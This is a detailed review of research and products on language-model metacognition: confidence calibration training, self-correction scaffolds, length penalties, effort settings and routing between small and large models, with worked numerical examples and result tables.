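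### A handbook of methods

In *Metacognitive Reuse*, Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025) shortened reasoning in a different way. Models often rederive the same rule, such as the formula for the sum of a series, each time a problem needs it. The researchers had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solve a problem, review its solution and write down anything reusable as a named instruction. One instruction is to count possibilities digit by digit to avoid missing any or counting any twice.

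One handbook contains 785 instructions made from 1,000 MATH problems, and another contains 1,457 made from 60 past AIME problems. For each new question, the software adds relevant instructions to the prompt. It selects them by topic for MATH questions, and for each AIME question it selects the 40 instructions most similar to the question.

With the handbook, the Llama model and Qwen3-32B used up to 46% fewer tokens while matching or improving on their usual accuracy. The benefit held when Didolkar and colleagues compared the models with and without it under the same token limits, a test that has not been done for many stopping methods. The instructions make the prompt longer, but reading tokens takes less computation than writing them, and a service can process the instructions once and reuse the result.

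Writing the handbook also uses tokens. The MATH version took three calls per problem, each limited to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most about 25 million. If the handbook then saved 2,000 tokens per question, it would offset that maximum after about 12,000 questions.

Despite the paper's title, the saving is poor evidence of better self-judgement. The model doesn't estimate whether its current answer is right or whether more work would help, and the researchers built the MATH handbook from all the model's solutions, including wrong ones. A student who looks up a formula also finishes sooner without getting better at knowing when to stop. But because the handbook reduces the work a problem needs, it could save tokens that a model would have to use even with a perfect stopping rule.

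In another experiment, the same Llama model made 16 short attempts at each AIME problem, turned them into a handbook for that problem, and then tried it again. Using the handbooks raised accuracy by up to 10% compared with criticising and revising an earlier attempt. It took more tokens than revision did, so the same technique produced both kinds of efficiency in different experiments.

### Finding and repairing a weak step

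*SSR*, short for Socratic Self-Refine (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), uses more computation to correct mistakes. The model first solves the problem, then divides its solution into small questions and answers. It answers each question several more times, given the steps before it. The confidence in a step is the share of these new answers that agree with the original.

Suppose one step gives 17 × 6 = 92. If one of five new attempts gives 92 and four give 102, the confidence in that step is 20%. If that is the lowest in the solution, the software takes the majority answer, 102, and asks the model to rewrite the solution with it. In practice, the model itself judges how well the answers agree, because they aren't always in a form a program can compare. The fullest version also checks the overall plan once, and it reduces computation by using the detailed method only when ordinary self-criticism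 finds no mistake.

The table compares this version with a single answer and with ordinary self-criticism, in which the model reviews and revises its whole solution. Shi and colleagues used 915 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions.

| Model and test | Single answer | Self-criticism | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, AIME 2025 | 37.0% | 53.7% | 62.0% |
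| GPT-5-mini, small sudokus | 42.4% | 63.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.2% | 18.6% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5, Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 26.6% | 29.6% |

Finding the weak step helped more than a general request to review the answer, which made GPT-5 slightly worse. Shi and colleagues say that the detailed checks take substantially more computation than ordinary self-criticism. They also report that the checks still beat single answers on the 2025 AIME when both use comparable computation, which is the relevant comparison for improvement without more scaling. However, GPT-5-mini was on a low effort setting, and raising it, which also uses more tokens, might give some of the same improvement without any scaffold.

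### Repeating the work without a reliable check

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used far more tokens to improve accuracy in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*. They had an 8-billion-parameter model solve a problem, then check and rewrite its solution for up to 80 rounds. They ran many such processes in parallel and chose the most common answer.

The method can work even if the checks are weak. Let a be the chance that a round turns a wrong solution into a right one, and b the chance that it turns a right one into a wrong one. If these stay the same from round to round, the share of right solutions approaches

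a ÷ (a + b).

With a = 3% and b = 1%, that is 75%. Progress is slow. A process that starts with a wrong solution has a 25% chance of being right after 10 rounds and a 72% chance after 80. A majority vote can succeed even when fewer than half the solutions are right, if the wrong ones give different answers.

The model had failed on nine of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, even with a majority vote among 128 attempts. The new method solved five of the nine. Average accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 problems and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 problems.

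One of the five problems took 80 rounds and about 10 million tokens, compared with about 11,000 tokens per AIME problem for the 14-billion-parameter model in the Meta-R1 experiment when it had no supervisor. The 10 million seem to cover only one process, since 80 rounds contain 160 calls of up to 64,000 tokens each. Each of the five problems had 64 processes, so the total could be many times higher. The results show that an 8-billion-parameter model can solve more problems than its ordinary attempts suggest, but the extra reasoning is itself a form of scaling.

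It also gives little evidence that the model judges its work well. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried a version that relied on the model's own verdicts, accepting a solution after five successful checks in a row and giving up after ten failures in a row. It solved only two of the nine problems, giving up too early on some and accepting wrong solutions on another. For this model, continuing regardless of its verdicts worked better than using them to decide when to stop.

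### Passing the question to a larger model or a person

A system can also use a model's self-judgement to decide which model should answer. In routing, software sends some questions to a small, cheap model and others to a large one. In one common arrangement, the small model answers first, and the software sends the questions with the lowest-confidence answers to the large model.

Suppose the small model costs 1 cent per question and gets 70 out of 100 right. The large one costs 10 cents and gets the same 70 right plus 20 more. Sending all 100 questions to the large model costs $10. Trying the small model first and passing on 30 questions costs $4. The system still gets 90 right if those are exactly the 30 the small model got wrong, but only about 76 if the software picks them at random. As with dividing tokens between questions, the saving alone doesn't measure how well the software chooses.

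Ackerman's delegation game, which is in effect a routing experiment, and the comparison of 20 models suggest that models are poor at judging when another model would do better. This matters less when the large model is better at almost everything, because estimating the question's difficulty may then be enough to decide which model should answer. ADAPT, a method from November 2026, trains the small model, so it doesn't test what a model can do with its weights unchanged.

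An agent deciding whether to ask a person for help faces a similar choice. If a mistake would cost $50 and asking takes $2 of someone's time, an agent that is 80% sure of its action should ask, because going ahead carries an expected loss of $10. If it wrongly believes it is 98% sure, it will calculate an expected loss of only $1 and go ahead. The Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested became more overconfident during long tasks, so under this rule they would have asked for help less often just when they needed it.

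### Results on stronger models

Most of these savings come from open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, released in 2025. A stronger model may waste fewer tokens to begin with. On GSM8K, the 14-billion-parameter model in the Meta-R1 experiment used 2,129 tokens per problem without a supervisor, while the 32-billion one used 875. The smaller supervisor cut token use by 68% for the 14-billion model and 26% for the 32-billion one.

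The larger model also gained less accuracy in the one direct comparison between a small and a large commercial model. On Humanity's Last Exam, Socratic Self-Refine added 5.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 1.6 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 gain is about 15 questions out of 915, so chance could account for much of it.

*Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a newer model, deepseek-v4-flash, and found no gain from having it review its answers to 100 reasoning questions. Accuracy was 74% with a single attempt and 73–74% with up to four. A rule ended the process once the model confirmed its answer, which kept the average to about two attempts. That saves computing compared with making four attempts, but it is still twice as many as answering once. With only 100 questions, the experiment could have missed a difference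 of a few points.

Liu and colleagues' survey describes a study in which prompts to reflect could harm reasoning models below about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models found some of their errors but introduced new ones while correcting them. A scaffold may therefore help most with models that can carry out a correction reliably but don't yet make it unprompted.

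## Experiments that train models to judge and manage their own reasoning

Unlike a scaffold, which works around a model's habits, training can change them. Developers already train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so one way to improve metacognition without a larger model is to change what that training rewards.

### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

In a common form of reasoning training, a model makes several attempts at each question, and a program gives 1 point to each right answer and 0 to everything else. Training then makes attempts that score above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

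| Attempt | Reward | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Right after 2,000 tokens | 1 | +0.5 |
| Right after 12,000 tokens | 1 | +0.5 |
| Wrong, but "95% sure" | 0 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.5 |

The reward doesn't depend on how long the model takes or how sure it is. Training therefore encourages both right attempts equally, although one took six times as many tokens, and discourages an honest "I don't know" as strongly as a confident mistake. A model with a 5% chance of guessing right scores 0.05 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so it learns to guess. It may still pick up good habits indirectly, because an attempt that includes a useful check is more likely to be right.

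*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) measured how ordinary reinforcement learning affected a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy on questions like those in its training rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. Afterwards, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 37 percentage points, the same scores it would get by claiming to be 100% sure every time. On six other question sets, accuracy hardly changed, but calibration error rose from 40 to 46 points. But *Thinking Out Loud* found that reinforcement learning improved calibration, so the effect probably varies with the model and its earlier training.

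### A reward for honest confidence

A proper scoring rule scores confidence so that forecasters do best on average by reporting their true beliefs. Damani and colleagues used the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows the penalty for a model that has a 70% chance of being right.

| Confidence reported | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
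|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Their method, RLCR, subtracts this penalty from the usual reward:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − (confidence − result)².

If the model reports its confidence honestly, its average reward is p², where p is its chance of being right, so it always does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. An answer with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while an answer the model knows is wrong, reported with 0% confidence, gets no penalty but a reward of 0. Some proper scoring rules don't have this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would get 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

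Damani and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 20,000 questions, each with several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer in two-thirds of the cases. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence figure. The table compares RLCR with ordinary reinforcement learning and with three ways of getting better confidence from the ordinarily trained model.

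| Source of confidence | AUROC, familiar questions | Calibration error | AUROC, other collections | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, stated confidence | 0.50 | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Ordinary training, probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 36 | 0.60 | 42 |
| Ordinary training plus a probe | 0.55 | 10 | 0.53 | 38 |
| Ordinary training plus a second model that judges answers | 0.66 | 7 | 0.58 | 24 |
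| RLCR, stated confidence | 0.69 | 3 | 0.68 | 21 |

RLCR cost little or no accuracy. It scored 62.1% on familiar questions, against 63.0% for ordinary training, and 56.2% against 53.9% on the others.

On familiar questions, most of the improvement was in calibration. A model that reported 62% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.235, and RLCR's was 0.21. The ordinarily trained model's token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR did, so RLCR may mainly have taught the model to report a signal it already had. RLCR helped more on unfamiliar questions, where its AUROC was 0.68 and the best alternative's was 0.60.

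In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR cut the calibration error from 26 to 10 points. One version of the model first learned to imitate 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. It had the best calibration, but its accuracy in other subjects dropped sharply. Such side effects make training riskier than a scaffold.

### Confidence that matches consistency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state confidence that matches how consistently they give the same answer when asked repeatedly. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia nine times out of ten, "90% sure" is faithful in this sense, even though the answer is wrong.

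Their training rewards faithful confidence, along with accuracy, calibration and correct formatting. The new part, RLMF, asks the model to predict what share of its own confidence figures are faithful. When an attempt is already more faithful than average, RLMF multiplies the extra credit it gets for this by 1 + Z, where

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

If 75% of the figures are faithful and the model predicts 75%, the credit doubles. If it predicts 25%, the multiplier is 1.75.

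The table gives average faithfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, across ten tests. The middle column shows results from the same training without the multiplier.

| Model | Before training | Without the multiplier | With RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with a prompt designed to improve faithfulness. The two small models were trained on only 2,000 trivia questions, yet they improved on every test, including mathematics. Some of the gain may come simply from giving faithfulness more weight, because the multiplier is never below 1.

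Better faithfulness didn't always make confidence a better guide to the truth. With the multiplier, the Brier score improved from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen but worsened from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama.

### Training a model to say whether it knows

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* describes ESMA, the training method that brought Qwen models of every size tested to an AUROC of about 0.75. ESMA is an evolution strategy that makes many copies of a model with small random changes to their weights, tests them all, and moves the model's weights towards those of the copies that did best. For each question, a copy gives its answer in one conversation and says whether it knows the answer in a separate one.

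| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2 points | 1 point |
| Wrong answer | 0 points | 1 point |

Under this scheme, a copy that deliberately answers wrongly and always says it doesn't know would get only half the reward. It could get the full reward if the reward depended only on agreement between the two replies.

Park and colleagues used a version of d′ that compares how often a model claims to know the answer when it is right and when it is wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gives the clearest result because its accuracy barely changed, from 42.9% before training to 41.9% after. Its d′ score rose from 0.20 to 0.93, about the same as GPT-5.2's 0.94 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.95. The 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.29 to 1.02, but its accuracy also rose by more than 15 points.

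The training also made the models better at abstaining. Park and colleagues told them to say "I don't know" when they didn't know an answer, an instruction that was not part of ESMA training. The share of questions on which the 3-billion-parameter model correctly answered or correctly abstained rose from 59.9% to 78.1%. The other two model sizes gained 12.3 and 6.7 percentage points.

Park and colleagues also checked whether the model was only recognising familiar subjects. They taught the smallest model facts about fictional events, then applied ESMA using only real trivia. Its score on the fictional facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, but the share of its yes-or-no reports that matched its answers fell from 53.9% to 49.0%. The reports contained more information about what the model knew, but its threshold for saying "yes" was wrong.

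### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

A better confidence score doesn't show what a model has learned to detect. To investigate what models learn, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained 10 small open models to predict, before answering, their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic.

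The models answered without written reasoning, so the researchers could read the probability that a model gave each option. A model's accuracy on a question was the probability it gave to the right option. Its consistency measured how far it concentrated its probability on one option, whether right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0, and one that puts it all on a single option scores 1.

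Suppose a model gives option B 97% and the other three options 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is right, but its accuracy is 0.97 if B is right and 0.01 if C is right. A model therefore can't use consistency alone to judge whether its confident answers are right.

Yax and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights and a probe to each model, and trained both to predict accuracy. They tested the models on topics they had left out of training, which in medicine were ophthalmology, physiology and skin disease.

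On these held-back topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. Part of the increase may come from how the researchers measured confidence, because the untrained models had to state a percentage, whereas the probe supplied a continuous value for the trained ones. The percentages that models state are coarse. In an experiment described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, three values made up over 75% of leading models' answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

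Despite the correlation of 0.73, the confidence predictions had a serious flaw. After training on medicine, Qwen3.5-9B was confident about the held-back questions it got right, but also about many it reliably got wrong. Its confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance, though its accuracy was close to zero on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option. Someone who rechecked only its low-confidence answers would find the questions on which it wavered but miss many of those it reliably got wrong.

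In arithmetic, the same model did much better: its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. However, the held-back topic was easy multiplication, and the training had included easy addition and harder multiplication. When models trained on arithmetic moved to academic and medical questions, their confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The confidence of models trained on academic or medical questions followed consistency on every test, including arithmetic.

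Across 38,581 test questions, confidence gradually shifted from being closer to accuracy to being closer to consistency as the questions became less similar to the training data.

The models became consistent early in training. Later, they learned how well they did on particular training questions, until their confidence on those questions matched their accuracy almost perfectly, but in the academic and medical subjects this didn't extend to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare this later learning to what an outside observer could learn from the model's results. An observer who sees that a model is good at long addition still can't judge how much it knows about eye disease.

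They suggest that a model may be unable to detect its confident errors without an outside check, because its training text contains both true and false statements and it can become confident in either. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found such errors in two models given no extra training. Each model answered 100 trivia questions, then answered them three more times. In six of the 17 cases where the original answer was wrong, all three new answers supported it.

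But Meyer and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence predicted correctness much better than agreement between answers did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. Stated confidence may therefore reflect more than consistency in some models, although the data included only 17 errors and three extra answers give only a rough measure of consistency.

The gains from RLCR and ESMA on new subjects could also come largely from models getting better at reporting how consistent their answers are. That would still be useful, because consistency is a good guide to correctness when a model is usually right about what it is sure of. To catch confident mistakes, a model may need something to check its answers against, such as marked answers in the same subject, a reference work or a calculation. Written reasoning sometimes provides such a check. For example, putting x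 = 7 back into an equation can expose an error that the model would otherwise repeat every time. Yax and colleagues' models couldn't write out any reasoning.

### Training self-criticism

*Double-Checker* (2025) trains reasoning models to look for mistakes in their finished solutions. The model critiques its solution, revises it and repeats the process. On several tests of mathematics and other subjects, this was consistently more accurate than comparable methods, often by a large margin.

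Each round of criticism takes more tokens, so part of the gain may come from scaling. The most informative comparison would be with a model trained on the same solutions without the critiques, because practice on good solutions can raise accuracy by itself. Training in self-checking may have wider benefits, since Liu and colleagues' survey cites a study in which improving a model's ability to verify its answers also improved its reasoning.

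### Length penalties

The simplest way to teach economy is to charge for each token:

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − c × (number of tokens).

If the penalty c is 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, a right answer gets a reward of 0.96 after 2,000 tokens and 0.76 after 12,000, so training favours the shorter attempt. This is equivalent to the rule for the value of a computation, because another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than 2 percentage points.

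A high penalty on tokens teaches the model to give up. If a right answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.10 per 1,000 tokens, a right answer after 12,000 tokens scores −0.20, while a wrong answer given immediately scores about 0. The model would then score highest by giving up immediately on every problem that needs more than 10,000 tokens. De Sabbata and colleagues included a per-token penalty in their training method.

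*DART* (2025) uses examples instead of a penalty. It collects reasoning of different lengths for each problem, keeps the shortest version that is sufficient, and trains a model to imitate it. The examples are short for easy problems and longer for hard ones, so the model can learn to match the length of its reasoning to the difficulty.

### Choosing whether to think at all

Some methods teach a model to choose whether to reason before answering. *ADaPT* (2026) first trains a model to answer both with and without reasoning, then uses reinforcement learning to improve how it chooses between them. The table compares ADaPT with ordinary reasoning training of the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

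| Test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, ADaPT | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 85.1% | 85.8% | 81% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 93.2% | 93.1% | 72% |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 81.4% | 80.8% | 41% |
| Olympiad problems | 42.8% | 40.9% | 37% |
| AIME 2024 | 18.7% | 18.3% | 19% |

The model saved most on the easy tests, as theory says it should.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) uses the model's confidence directly to decide whether it should reason. The model first gives each possible decision a probability. If the highest is at least 90%, it returns that decision, and otherwise it reasons before answering. On 7,800 test questions, the version with 27 billion parameters answered 39% immediately and got 96% of those right. On the rest, its immediate choice would have been right only 57% of the time, and reasoning raised accuracy to 93%.

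Overall accuracy was therefore about 94%, compared with about 72% if the model had always answered immediately. Skipping reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 points, which would be the loss if reasoning had corrected every mistake among the immediate answers.

### Outsiders who trim a released model

A company can train another developer's model to think less. BottleCap AI, which sells more efficient versions of open models, did this with Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. In *ThinkingCap* (2026), the firm reports that the retrained model uses 38.9% fewer thinking tokens on average across 12 tests, while average accuracy fell only from 75.18% to 75.03%. The clearest loss was on a test of reasoning over long documents, where the model used 59.3% fewer thinking tokens and accuracy fell by 4 points.

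Caveman's *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026) reports a similar change to Inkling-2-Mini, an open model from Thinking Machines. Caveman says its version, which it released for free, uses 43.1% fewer reasoning tokens at one of the model's high effort settings and keeps 100.5% of the original's accuracy. The reduction might be smaller for a less wordy model, since Inkling-2-Mini used 74% more tokens than average, according to Artificial Analysis figures that Caveman cites.

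Both sets of figures come from the firms that made the changes. They are still good evidence that these models wrote far more than they needed to, and that an outsider could remove much of the excess without changing the models' size or pretraining.

### Better judgement or a shorter habit?

A model may use fewer tokens because it has become better at recognising when it has reasoned enough, or because it has learned to write less about everything. Only the first is better metacognition. Writing less about everything would cut roughly the same share of tokens from every problem, including problems that need the longer reasoning.

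ThinkingCap's effect looks more like a general habit than ADaPT's does. Its savings shrank only slightly as the problems got harder, from 39% to 36% to 33% on three mathematics competitions where Gemma's accuracy was 86%, 82% and 73%. Part of the saving came from fewer loops, in which a model repeats itself without making progress. On the hardest competition, the share of attempts that looped fell from 17.0% to 4.5%. The model may have learned to detect when it was stuck, or training may just have weakened its tendency to repeat text.

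Caveman describes its training as removing repeated self-checks and dead ends. In one example, Inkling-2-Mini and Caveling-2-Mini each had to write a program that counts how many items are popular enough to recommend. Inkling-2-Mini used 778 tokens for thinking. It worked through a sample case, miscounted, saw that its result didn't match the expected one and found its mistake. Caveling-2-Mini skipped the check and used 48 tokens. Both programs worked, so the check was unnecessary here, but it could have exposed a faulty program.

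At the low effort setting, Caveling-2-Mini saved 26.4% of the tokens but kept only 95.6% of the original's accuracy, which suggests that some of the deleted reasoning was useful. A model with good judgement would have cut less of its reasoning when it was already being brief.

Even ADaPT's pattern doesn't prove that the model monitors its own progress. The model could have learned that common-sense questions need little thought and olympiad problems need a lot, much as Yax and colleagues' models learned their typical accuracy on familiar kinds of sum. The StartLux-Decision result is more convincing because the model's confidence indicated which of its immediate answers to trust. A stricter test would check whether the trained model, given the same problem several times, stops sooner on the attempts that have already reached the right answer. Cutting the original model's reasoning to the same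 average length would show how much brevity alone achieves.

### Learning when to consult a larger model

ADAPT (unrelated to ADaPT) is one of several methods that train a small model to consult a larger one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why such training is difficult. Before training, models often chose to solve nearly every question themselves, even though they could delegate. If a model makes the same choice in every attempt at a question, all the attempts get the same reward, and reinforcement learning has no better attempt to encourage. The training therefore starts with questions that the model sometimes solves itself and sometimes delegates, then moves on to the full set.

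Models can also ask for help too often. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models could consult an expert of stated accuracy in exchange for a points penalty. All seven sometimes did so when it guaranteed a lower score. Even at the largest penalty, they consulted the expert at rates from 20.8% to 94.1%. The rates also differed between conditions in which consulting had the same expected score, so the models weren't simply comparing their own chances of being right with the expert's.

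*Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration* (2026) trains a small model with an added reward for calibrated confidence and passes its low-confidence questions to a large model. On kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, this cost 21.5% less in mathematics and 16.8% less in other subjects than using the large model alone. Accuracy fell by less than two points.

*RelayLLM* (2026) trains a small model to call on a large one partway through an answer. Its rewards differ between questions the small model can solve alone, questions it can solve only with help, and questions neither model can solve. This fits the theory, since help is worth requesting only when it can change the result. In *Learning to Ask* (2026), the small model learns to ask the large one short questions that use few resources. But when it asks depends only weakly on how hard the problem is (rank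 correlation 0.16), so it may have learned a routine more than how to judge when it needs help.

A developer can get some of the same benefit without training either model. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) presents ARIA, a method that uses a small separate controller to decide when a cheap model should get advice from a stronger one. The controller's only inputs are how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output contains a recognised error, and whether the cheap model has already had advice. These inputs make 24 possible situations, and the controller learns from experience in which ones advice is worth the cost.

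On 50 software repair tasks, the cheap model succeeded 18% of the time for $11.48, and the strong one 62% of the time for $45.90. With ARIA, the cheap model succeeded 48% of the time for $22.09. ARIA balanced success and cost better than asking a language model to decide when to give advice, or giving a similar amount of advice at random moments. It is designed to ignore the cheap model's reported confidence, so a developer may not need a model that can judge its own limits for this purpose.

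### Does reinforcement learning build skills or select them?

How far training can improve metacognition depends partly on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or makes it use existing ones more often. Herd suspects that it mostly selects existing skills. The best-known evidence for that view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with many.

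Suppose the original model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training raises its chance on one to 90% but lowers its chance on the other to 0%. With one attempt at each, the average success rate rises from 10% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve both, but the trained model can solve only one. Yue and colleagues also found that the original models could already produce the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, distillation from a stronger model could add new kinds of reasoning.

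Success over many attempts isn't a perfect measure of ability, because a model that tries hundreds of times can reach a short numerical answer by luck. The result may also depend on which problems the training uses. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original abilities if the problems follow a curriculum, or planned sequence. If a model fails every attempt at a hard problem, all the attempts earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Practice on easier problems may help it solve the hard one occasionally, and training can then reinforce those successes.

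If reinforcement learning mainly selects among behaviours a model already has, metacognition could improve quickly and with little compute. Models already check their work, change method and stop early some of the time, so training would only have to make them do so at the right moments. The early learning in Yax and colleagues' experiment fits this account, since the models soon learned to use their own consistency and could apply that skill to any subject. But the gains would stop once a model made good use of the signals and skills it had. Further progress would then need better pretraining or distillation from a stronger model. Distillation carries a risk, though, since it weakened small models' self-judgement in the digit-puzzle experiments.

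If reinforcement learning can also build new skills, rewarding models for reporting their confidence honestly and reasoning economically could keep producing gains for longer. But in that case, more of the current reasoning training might build the same skills without any special reward, as one of Herd's readers expected, and the improvement would come from scaling.

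## Commercial evidence: what developers gain and lose by working on this

Someone has to pay for training, whether it builds metacognitive skills or only selects them. Herd expects developers to pay because better metacognition might let them get more out of each model they have. Their products show that they already care how long a model reasons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published detailed accounts because it is selling shares to the public. These show how much it spends on computing and how much of that goes on serving customers.

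### Effort settings

Most leading models now have an effort setting, which lets a user or programmer choose how much the model reasons. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six levels for each of the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic added the setting to its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that users can turn it down for summaries and up for work that needs more analysis. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, a guide for programmers, describes a finer control for the open model Inkling, with effort set as a number from 0 to just under 1 and a default of 0.9. The software puts this number in a message that the model reads before the conversation.

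When a model has an effort setting, the user helps decide how much it thinks. Someone who picks "low" for a question that turns out to be hard may get a hasty answer, and someone who leaves the setting on "high" pays for thinking that easy questions don't need. The model still has some freedom to decide how much to think within each level.

Raschka describes two ways to train a model to match the length of its reasoning to an effort label. In fine-tuning, the developer shows the model examples that pair each label with reasoning of the desired length. In reinforcement learning, the developer puts the label in the prompt and adjusts the penalty for length to match. OpenAI hasn't published its method, but Raschka suspects that it combines the two.

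For Inkling, Thinking Machines has disclosed that it stated the effort level in each training prompt and adjusted the cost of each token accordingly. Raschka thinks the reward was probably something like

reward = result − λ(e) × (number of tokens),

where e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the price of a token, which falls as e rises. Suppose the price per 1,000 tokens is 0.05 at low effort and 0.005 at high effort, and a right answer earns 1. If 4,000 more tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 70% to 80%, they would add 0.10 to the expected reward. At low effort they cost 0.20, so the model should stop. At high effort they cost 0.02, so it should continue.

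This setting splits the rule for the value of a computation between person and model. The person decides how large a gain justifies more thinking, and the model has to estimate what more thinking would gain. A model that makes this estimate well is using metacognition. But a model could also follow a lower setting by writing half as much about everything, which requires no estimate.

Raschka's survey of open models shows how much work developers put into these controls.

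| Model | What the user can choose | How the developer trained it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Reasoning on or off, with an optional token limit | Examples with and without reasoning |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Off, medium or regular | Examples from another model's medium setting, then reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek V4 | None, high or maximum | Separate versions with different length limits and penalties, then merged into one model |
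| Kimi K3 | Low, high or maximum | Nine specialist versions, one for each level in each of three kinds of work, then merged |

Kimi K3's reward for simple checkable tasks is unusually harsh on answers that go over the token budget. These earn −1 whether right or wrong, while answers within the budget earn 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A model close to its limit therefore does better to guess than to keep working and risk going over. This teaches it to track its length, but also to submit answers it has little reason to believe.

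Moonshot, a leading developer, trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, with a method called Toggle, which has no user setting. Training alternated between phases with a token budget and phases without one. Moonshot based the budget for each problem on the lengths of the model's own correct answers, and applied it only once the model solved that problem often enough. In a test on the related model K2 Thinking, Toggle cut token use by about 25–30% with little change in scores. The training covered mathematics and programming, but the saving carried over to general science and knowledge questions. The result doesn't show whether the model learned to notice when it was finished or just to write less.

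Researchers have also published methods that outsiders can copy. ThinkDial, from He, Yuan and colleagues (2025), trains a model with three levels of effort, and the medium one uses half as many tokens with a performance loss of under 10%. *E1*, a paper on controlling effort through reinforcement learning, separates the user's role from the model's more clearly. It lets the user ask for a relative amount of effort instead of a fixed number of tokens, which would require knowing in advance how hard the problem is. At the highest level, the trained model adjusts the length of its output to the problem's difficulty.

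### Adaptive thinking and the GPT-5 router

Some products leave more of the choice to the model. Anthropic offers a manual mode and "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides whether to reason and for how long. OpenAI's API has effort levels but no adaptive option, according to *Reasoning Controls*, documentation from Pipelex, whose tool works with both companies' models. This difference may mean little, since OpenAI's models can also vary how long they reason within a level, as its agents did when they worked harder on larger circuits.

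The best-known attempt to automate the choice was the router that OpenAI launched with GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT users had previously picked from a long list of models. The router sent each message to a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools it needed and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on signals such as when users switched models by hand.

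GPT-5's router broke on its first day, which made the model seem less capable than it was. Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had stopped automatic routing for users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. These users now got the fast model by default. By July 2026, Raschka could no longer find the automatic mode in ChatGPT's menu. He guesses that OpenAI removed it because it was "more miss than hit".

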